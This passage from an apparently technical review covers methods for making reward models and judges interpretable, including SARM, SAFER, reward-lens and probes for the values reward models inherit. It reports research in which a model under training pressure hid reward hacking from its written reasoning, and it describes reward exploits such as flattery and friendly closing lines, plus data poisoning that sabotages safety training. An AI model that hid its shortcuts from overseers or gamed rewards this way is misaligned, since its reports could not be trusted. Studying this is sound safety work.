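|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
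| Verdict only | 67.4% | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| Wang and colleagues' reward | 66.6% | 83.6% | 40.2% | 18.9% |
| EnGRICH | 70.3% | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

The IFEval column is the most informative because a program, rather than a language model, checks whether the policy followed instructions such as a word limit. Only the EnGRICH policy improved on IFEval.

In the table, the Qwen team's reward did no better than rewarding verdicts alone, but it had only a fifth of the data. It needs human reasons for every example, so it could use only the 12,000 comparisons that had them, while the verdict-only run had all 60,000. Coming within a point with that much less data is a respectable result, though the need for human reasons supports the complaint that the original method is hard to scale.

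EnGRICH's critiques still have many faults. Among the Gemma model's critiques that reached the right verdict, GPT-5.5 judged 17.1% unreliable after comparing them with human critiques. Without the reward for key points, the figure was 25.8%. Li and colleagues also had other models use the critiques to revise answers, and EnGRICH's led to larger improvements than those from the other methods. This is evidence that EnGRICH's critiques contain real information about the answers.

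DECERT can give credit to a sound reason that no annotator thought of, which is an advantage for someone inspecting a reward model. However, a language model decides which differences matter, so its blind spots become part of the training. EnGRICH starts from what people said, but MetaCritic has to predict what they would have said about the other 48,000 pairs. The two papers use different base models and mostly different benchmarks, so their results don't show which works better.

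### Learning to sound right

All three methods grade text. If a judge decides by length and writes that B is longer, the reward for reasons discourages that statement. The judge can then stop deciding by length or stop mentioning it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists "faithfulness bias" among the problems that arise when a training reward is used as a proxy for the true quality of reasoning.

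The fall in one-sided praise from 62% to 0.05% in the Qwen experiment could mean that the model judged better or that it stopped writing down shortcuts it still used. The gains in accuracy, and the smaller effect of answer order in DECERT's tests, suggest that the judging itself improved. But some shortcuts may have survived without appearing in the text.

The nearest evidence that this can happen comes from a policy. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which training pressure reached the model's written thoughts. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the thoughts, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the thoughts rose from 11.2% to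 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the pressure on the thoughts is the likely cause.

The comparison with reward models is imperfect. Google's policy earned reward for a successful hack whether or not its thoughts mentioned the hack, whereas a judge is rewarded for using a shortcut only when the shortcut picks the right answer. But the verdict-only runs showed that shortcuts often pick the right answer, and a judge that keeps using one while writing the expected reasons would receive the full reward under any of these methods.

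Planted labels like those Marioriyad and colleagues used would help detect this. A researcher could test a judge on answers with false dates, both before and after training it on reasons. If the dates affected its verdicts as much after training as before, and its reasons still never mentioned them, the training would have improved only the wording of the reasons.

Another option is to reward the link between reasons and decision directly. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this for a policy that decides whether to intervene or stay silent:

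reward = (1 if the decision is right, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if the judge decides differently when its reasoning is cut short, and 0 otherwise. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to rate how good the reasoning sounds. But a judge trained this way could earn the bonus by arguing for the worse answer at first and switching at the end, which would make its reasons harder to trust than before.

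## SARM: a reward score built from sparse features

Zhang and colleagues' SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model) computes its score as a sum of signals inside the network, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A language model described the signals afterwards. SARM itself writes no reasons, which a judge can learn to improve without changing how it decides. To avoid the cost of attribute ratings like ArmoRM's, Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on ordinary A-or-B comparisons.

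### The sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama-3 8B. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one concept.

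An encoder computes the features z from the activations x, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, and b is a learned offset. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations (a column of W_dec), and the decoder rebuilds x by adding up the K selected directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Because only K directions can be used at a time, training favours those that recur in many texts, but the loss doesn't require them to make sense to a person.

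Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features as activations and set K to 3/64 of the number of activations. For the 8B model, that makes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They trained the autoencoder on the model's middle layer, using about a billion tokens of web text.

SARM learns its features only from the activations at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. Features learned from every token tend to capture surface patterns, such as a particular word. A reward depends on the meaning of the whole answer, and the activations at the end of a sentence capture more of that meaning.

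### One weight per feature

To turn this into a reward model, Zhang and colleagues cut off the language model's upper half, kept the encoder, discarded the decoder and gave each feature one weight:

reward = w_1 × z_1 + w_2 × z_2 + … + w_M × z_M

where M is the number of features. SARM reads the features once, at the last token of the answer. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss on 80,000 public comparisons from Skywork, a developer of reward models. The encoder stayed frozen, but training adjusted the weights and also the lower half of the language model, which supplies the encoder's input.

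Zhang and colleagues then ran SARM on RM-Bench, collected the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what those passages had in common. Rarely active features got no description.

In an invented example with three features, a user asks how to read a coworker's private messages. Answer A declines and suggests talking to the coworker. Answer B gives instructions and ends by inviting further questions. That invitation happens to activate a feature labelled "ethical considerations".

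| | Practical guidance (weight +0.5) | Illegal instructions (weight −0.6) | Ethical considerations (weight +0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 + 0 + 0.56 = 0.76 |
| Answer B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 − 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.10 |

A reader can see why the reward model prefers B. The penalty for illegal instructions subtracted 0.60, but the other two features added more than that. If a developer doubles the penalty to −1.2, B's reward falls to 0.50 and the model prefers A, whose reward stays at 0.76 because the feature isn't active there. Any weight below −0.94 would reverse the preference.

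A real SARM score can have 192 terms instead of three. The example weights that Zhang and colleagues print are all smaller than 0.001, so the explanation of a score is a long list of small contributions. The list could probably be shorter. With a three-billion-parameter model, reducing the number of active features allowed from the usual 144 to 48 lowered the score on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 62.5 to 62.0.

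### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

The table compares the larger SARM with ArmoRM, Skywork's 8B reward model, and two altered versions of SARM. One initializes the encoder with random weights instead of weights from a trained autoencoder. The other uses an autoencoder trained on every token.

| | ArmoRM | Skywork 8B (v0.2) | SARM | SARM, random encoder | SARM, every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 66.5 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
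| Factuality | 65.7 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| Precise instructions | 41.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Maths | 66.1 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Focus | 76.6 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 |
| Ties | 66.3 | 71.7 | 79.6 | 64.9 | 72.5 |

SARM kept only half of its language model but still beat the Skywork model. Most of the lead comes from "Ties", where a prompt has several equally good answers, and SARM did worse on safety and factuality. Skywork's later 8B model scores 84.1, well ahead of both. So building the score from sparse features didn't obviously reduce accuracy in 2025, but there's no sign that it gives the best accuracy.

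Zhang and colleagues attribute SARM's accuracy partly to its interpretable features, because the random encoder did 5.2 points worse. That comparison shows that training the autoencoder helped, but to show that sparse features beat the ordinary design, they would need to train the same shortened language model with an ordinary output layer. The random encoder's result also suggests some caution about the features, because the model still scored higher than ArmoRM without any autoencoder training. A sum of this form can therefore predict preferences reasonably well even if nobody has tried to make its terms meaningful.

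### The safety edit

To test whether SARM can be corrected, Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with the better answers in RM-Bench's safety section, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored RewardBench 2 again. The scores of good answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed.

The rise follows from the formula, since a larger weight has to change the score wherever the feature is active. The experiment also showed that the feature was active mostly on the intended answers, on a different benchmark from the one used to choose it, which is a real success for the method. However, the "other" scores combined bad answers to safety prompts with answers to every other kind of prompt, so they might not have revealed an increase in the scores of some unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not report whether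 the edited model ranked more pairs correctly.

The SARM researchers also did not train a policy on the edited model or any other version of SARM. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty whose side effects appeared only in the trained policy, so a shift in SARM's scores is weak evidence that a policy trained on the edited model would be safer.

### What the labels describe

The "ethical considerations" feature in the invented example is based on a real one, feature 60427. GPT-4o described it as related to communication, privacy and ethics, with no clear exceptions. The passages that activate it include a warning against asking for sensitive information by email, a proposal to discuss equality and respect, and the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

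That last sentence has nothing to do with ethics, but it often comes at the end of an answer, where SARM reads its features. Other features with positive weights are active on similar endings, such as "guidance and support" on "Take care!" and "general advice" on "Happy reading!". These features may partly detect friendly closing lines. If so, a policy trained on SARM could earn reward by adding such a line to every answer, and a developer who trusted the labels would think the policy was becoming more ethical and supportive.

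Labels can also blur the difference between a subject and an attitude towards it. In the published version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, a feature called "profanity" is active both on a description of a foul-mouthed robot and on "I made a decision to stop cussing." The boundaries between features are also less clear than their names suggest. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

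A few examples can't show how common such problems are. In their work on CoCo, Wang and colleagues trained SARM on two datasets and measured the fidelity of its descriptions, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value.

| | preference-700K, SARM | preference-700K, CoCo | Reddit, SARM | Reddit, CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.063 | 0.357 | 0.162 | 0.421 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 75.7% | 83.6% | 62.7% | 68.6% |
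| Component agrees with full model | 64.4% | 97.4% | 68.3% | 92.9% |
| Removing component flips verdict | 0.66% | 1.29% | 1.40% | 7.23% |

SARM's descriptions predicted almost nothing on preference-700K. Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and trained SARM only once per dataset, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures. The comparison may also be unfair to SARM, because a description of a feature that is active on few examples has little to predict. But five human annotators who looked at examples from Reddit also rated CoCo's sets the most coherent and its descriptions the best.

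The sum is exact regardless of how GPT-4o describes the features, because the formula uses only activations and weights. If feature 60427 contributes 0.70 to a score, removing that contribution lowers the score by 0.70. ArmoRM also has an exact last step and an opaque earlier one, but its scores were at least trained to match ratings with the same names. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder trained without labels isn't guaranteed to learn features that match human concepts.

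A misnamed feature causes practical problems when someone edits the model. Suppose the developer in the invented example had tried to favour A by doubling the weight of "ethical considerations" to 1.4. A's reward would rise to 1.32, but the reward for B, the harmful answer, would rise to 1.80, and its lead would grow from 0.34 to 0.48. The developer could catch this by rescoring a few answers, but only if some were like B.

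Training on preferences may also have changed what the features respond to, because it updated the layers below the frozen encoder. If a feature has a positive weight, training can improve the reward model's predictions by adjusting those layers to activate the feature more strongly on anything people preferred, whether or not it fits the original concept. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions after this training, so they are based on the finished model. But the autoencoder learned to separate concepts using the earlier model's activations, which differ somewhat from the finished model's.

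### Whether the same features come back

If two autoencoders learn different features from the same network, neither list of features can be considered definitive. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues instead varied the amount of data, training autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with a reference trained on 500 million.

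A feature counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the reference, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means identical directions). The table shows the share recovered for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. BatchTopK limits the number of active features much as SARM's autoencoder does, while the ReLU design uses a penalty.

| | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
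|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Yet the smaller runs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't mean an autoencoder has found the same features. Looser matches were often misleading. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the 5-million run responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its closest match in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

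SARM's autoencoder learned from 50 million text sequences. Training on sentence endings implies one activation per sequence, which would make its training set about as large as the biggest of these reduced runs. Ghosh and colleagues tested ordinary language models and every kind of token, so their percentages may not apply to SARM. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether a second autoencoder would give SARM the same features.

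According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that change between runs carry little predictive signal and lie in groups of directions that do reproduce. The features that matter most to a reward might therefore be fairly stable.

Unstable features do limited harm when explaining a single score, because the encoder is part of SARM and the score is computed from its features. They matter more when an inspector wants to rule out that SARM rewards something. A SARM might reward flattery without having a feature labelled "flattery", because its autoencoder spread flattery across several features with other names, while another autoencoder might have isolated it. An inspector who found no "flattery" feature could then wrongly conclude that this SARM doesn't reward flattery.

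### SAFER: choosing training data by feature

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used sparse features to find the comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. They trained ordinary reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each finished model's activations, first from general text and then from the safety data.

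To find features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen answers (h⁺) with its total on rejected ones (h⁻):

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average total across features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 with the top rating. A feature counts as safe if s_i is positive and unsafe if it is negative. Each comparison gets a score of its own:

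pair score = (safe − unsafe activation per token, chosen answer) − (the same, rejected answer)

A high score means that a comparison strongly favours safe behaviour. To corrupt the data, Shi and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs, then trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench after they swapped 5% of the pairs, selected in different ways.

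| Pairs selected by | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Chance | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| Safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The safety features did by far the most selective damage. Swapping 0.5% of the pairs, or about 500, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. The pattern was the same in the larger model and in variants with other numbers of features. This is better evidence than SARM's shift in scores, because Shi and colleagues retrained the reward model and also measured its accuracy outside safety. They acknowledge that someone could use the same method to sabotage a reward model without visibly harming its general performance.

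Cleaning the data worked less well. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one, while removing random pairs gave 93.0% and 94.3%. But when Shi and colleagues used 16 features instead of 32 in the smaller model, removing the lowest-scoring 4% also gave 93.0%, the same as removing random pairs. The gains are small and sensitive to the settings, so it's hard to say that the features reliably identify bad data.

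The labels in SAFER are no more dependable than SARM's. The highest-ranked feature, number 1472, has a positive score, so it is more active in the chosen answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to the harmful subject, which a refusal also mentions. Another feature, labeled "harmful or unsafe content", is on the unsafe list, but GPT-4o's description of it is about avoiding harm. In one of its examples, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, so the feature may be detecting needless refusals.

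SAFER can work despite such labels because its pair score uses only the sign of s_i and GPT-4o's judgement that a feature relates to safety. But someone who wanted to know what the reward model scores highly would need accurate descriptions.

The data selection doesn't show that the original reward model relied on these features, since they could simply be good at spotting clear-cut pairs. Shi and colleagues tested this more directly by multiplying the activation of one feature by five. GPT-4o had associated this feature, number 3389, with refusing harmful requests. The average score of chosen answers rose by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. This suggests that the feature influences the score, but the experiment covered only one feature and 40 pairs.

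### SparseRM and its policies

SARM and SAFER leave open how a policy would respond to a reward built from sparse features. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained policies with the help of such a reward. To build the reward, they left the language model unchanged and used publicly available autoencoders. For each task, they picked 128 features that were active more often in good answers and 128 more often active in bad ones. They measured how far the model's activations pointed in each feature's direction, and a small neural network turned these 256 numbers into a score.

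SparseRM takes little compute to train because training updates only the small network, but it loses SARM's main advantage. The network can combine the numbers in complicated ways, so we can't tell how much each feature contributed to the score. The choice of features mattered little to accuracy. On a safety dataset, SparseRM scored 94.4%, compared with 93.0% for a version that used random directions and 94.7% for one that used all of the activations.

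To train a policy, Liu and colleagues had it write a good and a bad answer to each question, and discarded the pair if SparseRM scored the supposedly bad answer higher. The policy then learned directly from the remaining pairs. With a nine-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy was 78.1% without filtering, 78.7% with filtering by the version that uses all activations, and 79.9% with filtering by SparseRM. Liu and colleagues think sparse directions work better on the policy's own answers, which differ from the training data. That is plausible, but the gap between the two reward models is only about a dozen of the 1,000 test examples. The test also measured only whether the policy gave a safe answer a higher probability than an unsafe one, not whether the answers it wrote were safe.

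## Reward-lens: tracing the score inside finished reward models

SARM's developers built it so that sparse features would determine its score. Most reward models are not designed this way, so inspectors have to analyze the finished network. *reward-lens*, a software library that Nadaf released in April 2026, splits a finished reward model's score into contributions from each part of the network. Nadaf tested it on ArmoRM and on Skywork's 8B reward model, which returns a single number.

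### One vector at the end

Inside both models, each token has a running list of 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 layers has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the running list. An ordinary reward model then computes the score from the final token's list, h, as

r = w · h + b

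where w is a fixed vector and b a constant. Because h is the sum of everything the network has added to it, the score splits into one term for each part:

r = w · embedding + w · attention_1 + w · MLP_1 + … + w · attention_32 + w · MLP_32 + b

The embedding is the list that the token starts with. Each term is that part's attribution, in points of reward.

A text generator allows the same split, but it ends in a separate vector for every token it could produce (about 128,000 in Llama 3), so a researcher first has to choose which tokens to compare. A reward model has only one such vector, and preference data already contains pairs of answers to compare.

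The split is exact in the formula but not quite exact in the network, because the network rescales h just before the output by a factor that depends on h. Nadaf treats this rescaling as part of w.

### Attribution and patching disagree

Attribution measures only what a part adds to the score directly. A part may matter more through its effect on later parts, which patching can detect. To patch a part, Nadaf ran the network on the preferred answer, replaced that part's output with its output from the rejected answer, let the later layers continue from there, and measured how much the score changed.

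Suppose answer A is a correct function and answer B has a bug. In an imaginary network, an early part detects bugs and a late part turns that signal into reward.

| | Adds to A's score | Adds to B's score | Attribution (difference) | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Late part | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution misses the early part because that part's signal doesn't point along w. Patching its output on B into the run on A makes the late part respond as if A had a bug, and A's score drops from 2 to −1.

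Nadaf computed attributions for 200 RewardBench pairs on each of three qualities: helpfulness, correctness and safety. In both models, the MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs, whatever the quality. In Skywork's model, the MLPs just before it were nearly as prominent. Patching pointed to the other end of the network. These are the largest values for one helpfulness pair in Skywork's model:

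| Largest by attribution | Points | Largest by patching | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 32 | 5.60 | MLP, layer 1 | 30.31 |
| MLP, layer 31 | 1.90 | MLP, layer 2 | 11.53 |
| MLP, layer 30 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 1 | 6.09 |

On the correctness pair, patching the attention parts of middle layers had the largest effects. Nadaf then ranked all 64 parts by attribution and by patching effect, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation would be near 1 if attribution predicted patching effects well.

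| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

This comparison used only one pair of answers per quality. Patching all 64 parts takes about half an hour per pair on one GPU, while attribution takes ten seconds. At that rate, patching the study's roughly 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks per model.

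Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, arguing that parallel paths can make up for a late MLP but nothing can replace an early layer. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it to compensate. If its 5.60 points are the difference between the two answers, replacing its output at the final token should change the score by roughly that much, yet Nadaf reports effects near zero. A more likely cause is that the library copies activations position by position, and only over the length that the two texts share. When the preferred answer is longer, its final token keeps its original activations, so patching the last MLP doesn't change the score.

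The figure of 30.31 is suspicious too. Skywork's scores for the two answers in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 points on average, so patching the first MLP apparently moved the score much further than swapping the whole answer would. The patch mixes two texts word by word, and the resulting activations may not resemble those of either text. Nadaf warns that patching can put a network into states that no real text produces, and the library includes a check for this, but the comparison used the plain version of patching. The disagreement is still a good reason not to read attributions as causes, but it is weak evidence that the early layers determine which answer wins.

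### What differs inside ArmoRM

ArmoRM has no single vector w, since its gate changes the weights with each prompt. Nadaf used a plain average of the nineteen score vectors instead of the gate's weights, so the results describe a score that ArmoRM never outputs.

With that approximation, ArmoRM looks less uniform than Skywork's model. Nadaf listed the ten parts with the largest attributions for each of four qualities, the fourth being verbosity. Any two lists shared nine or ten parts in Skywork's model, but only six to eight in ArmoRM. The difference in score between two answers also formed late and at a consistent depth in Skywork's model, but earlier and at much more variable depths in ArmoRM.

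Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multiple scores and gate. But ArmoRM's backbone stayed frozen during training, so the nineteen scores can't have made its layers specialise, and the trace leaves out the gate. The differences must come from the original backbone or from the averaged vector. Repeating the trace with the backbone's original score vector would help show which.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the activations that represent concepts, such as confidence, by contrasting texts that differ in them. The table shows four of the six concepts. The cosine measures how closely a concept's direction aligns with w, and the effect is the change in score per unit of the direction added to the activations.

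| | Skywork, cosine | Skywork, effect | ArmoRM, cosine | ArmoRM, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

No concept aligns closely with ArmoRM's averaged vector. The highest cosine is 0.080, though this is above the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions in a space this large. ArmoRM's effects are tiny mostly because its scores lie much closer together than Skywork's. Moving one unit along the helpfulness direction changes Skywork's score by about 13% of its typical gap between two answers, and ArmoRM's by about 10%.

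The concept names also look unreliable. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet adding either direction raises the score in both models. The directions probably capture something else that the contrasting texts had in common.

A separate set of probes compared answers that differed in one trait. Skywork's model gave lower scores to answers that were longer, more confident or more heavily formatted, while ArmoRM gave higher scores to confidence and formatting. Both gave much lower scores to flattery. The Skywork results conflict with the concept results, where adding verbosity, confidence or agreement raised the model's score. The probes can't resolve this conflict because they used only one to three pairs per trait, and Nadaf recommends at least 30.

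### Features for thanks and web addresses

A whole MLP does many things at once, so even a correct attribution to one would reveal little about what the model rewards. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann (2024) looked for smaller units by training sparse autoencoders on six layers of a reward model with about seven billion parameters, which gave about 32,000 features per layer. From a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons between assistant answers, they took the 2,000 on which the model's scores differed most. They estimated each feature's effect on the score with a linear approximation, then removed the 300 most promising features one at a time and measured the effect. Nadaf later recommended the same combination of attribution to search and intervention to confirm.

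Some of the features were easy to recognise. One was active on "I don't know", and removing it raised an answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others were active on pieces of web addresses, which the model scored so low that a made-up address ranked below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Features for "Thank you. No problem!" and for admitting a mistake raised the score.

Smith and Brinkmann then wrote new answers to exploit what they had found. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its score. Telling the user "You're right" and conceding an error raised it further, and the trick also worked for questions about whales, planets and *Huckleberry Finn*. These tests are much better evidence than a label, because the features predicted how the model would score new text. But removing the features usually closed only part of the gap in scores,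 so other causes remained unidentified. Features for film titles and famous names produced no working trick.

In the comments, a reader asked whether autoencoders were needed to find such biases, since developers already find them by looking at highly scored answers and editing them. Another reader counted strings in the training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons and only in the preferred answer in 199. This count would have suggested the same bias within minutes. Smith replied that features can help when an edit changes several things at once, because they show which change moved the score.

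Later evidence favours the sceptics. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers to detect 113 properties of text from a language model's activations. They added classifiers built on sparse features to five ordinary methods and used validation data to pick the best method for each property. The sparse-feature classifiers were best on 14 of the 113, and adding them slightly lowered average performance. They also showed no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. The study tested text generators, so reward models might differ, but Smith and Brinkmann made no such comparison.

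Correcting a finished reward model may not require sparse features. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect a bias in a reward model's activations, then removed the direction the classifier used. For length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, the first classifier separated the cases almost perfectly, but after the removal a new classifier could detect little of the bias. The one partial exception was length in a small Skywork model, where the new classifier still scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

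*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead intervenes on individual neurons tied to length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other surface traits. Both methods require someone to identify the bias first, and the paper acknowledges that its method may not extend beyond these five traits.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues used ten public reward models, including ArmoRM and Skywork's 8B model, to score single-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code, so they didn't have to guess at biases in advance.

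Two reward models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model put slurs and words for violence at the bottom, while the Llama model put mostly fragments of code there, though "homosexuals" was also near the bottom of its list. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear so often in the rejected, unsafe examples of the training data that reward models learn to score the words themselves low.

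They also compared the models with people, using a website where about 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things with Wikipedia pages. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Out of some 7,500 entries, visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it around 320th. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models put it around 6,591st. Five models chose "Unconditional love" as the greatest thing, and ArmoRM chose the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors were volunteers who may not represent other people, but that doesn't explain why the models disagree so much with one another.

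Common words tended to get higher scores. This could have been because positive words are more common in English, but the effect was still significant in five of the ten models after Christian and colleagues controlled for that. The effect was stronger when they asked for the worst thing ever, and it held in eight models. It may be left over from the original language models, which learned to predict common words.

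Unlike the other methods here, an exhaustive search can rule out a higher-scoring answer. The researchers scored the whole vocabulary, which established that no other one-token answer to that prompt scores higher than "LOVE" in the Gemma model. But Llama's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer answers they had to use an optimisation method that finds high-scoring text without proving that nothing scores higher. They also didn't test whether these preferences carry over to a policy trained on the reward.

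### Values inherited from pretraining

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that "love" and "freedom" were part of a pattern. They repeated the search with 54 prompts and two lists of words from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. When the researchers asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When they asked for the worst thing, these differences reversed.

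The original language models differ in the same way. To compare them directly, the researchers treated the difference between two language models as if a reward had caused it. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to an answer and q is the probability that Llama gives to it, a reward that turned Gemma into Llama would have to rise with log q − log p. That ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by how likely the token is:

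score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.01 and Llama gives it 0.4, the score is 0.76. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama has a larger ratio but a score of only about 0.000003. In the real comparison, "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

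The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, to test whether preference training removes this gap. On about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With a different dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. The same amount did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

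The experiments with identical data are strong evidence that part of a reward model's preferences comes from neither the annotators nor the developer's instructions. Reading every comparison in the training set would not explain why the models differ. Attribute labels wouldn't reveal the difference either, because two reward models could both have a "helpfulness" score and still favour different values.

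### Looking for a planted bias

None of these inspections shows how much it missed. A better test would be to plant a bias in a reward model and see whether people who don't know about it can find it. Planting one is easy, since biased examples can be enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format even when they make up less than 1% of the training data. Published studies seem to have come close to this test without running it.

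Shi and colleagues planted unsafe preferences in SAFER by swapping labels, but they did not test whether an inspector could find them afterwards. In a small test on a text generator, Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority, then compared several measures of the difference between the old and new models. The weighted score above recovered the ten words best. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they had a copy of the model from before the change, which an inspector often won't have.

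Marks, Abdullah and colleagues also started from a known reward in an older experiment, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), but they examined trained policies instead of reward models. They trained small language models to continue film reviews, with a reward that added up fixed ratings for each word, from −4 for the most negative to +4 for the most positive. They then trained a linear probe to recover these ratings from sparse features of the policy's activations. The probe got the sign right for 76% to 92% of words, depending on the model and whether the words were positive or negative. But the correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings was at most 0.093. For "precious", rated 2.7, it predicted −0.81.

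On a simpler task, telling positive from negative feedback, similar probes were at least 99.8% accurate. But the positive and negative examples were texts rewritten to be more or less harmful, which a probe could probably tell apart even in a language model that had never received any feedback. Removing features that GPT-4 had linked to the film-review task lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, but did not lower it in a third, so the features accounted for little of what the policies had learned.

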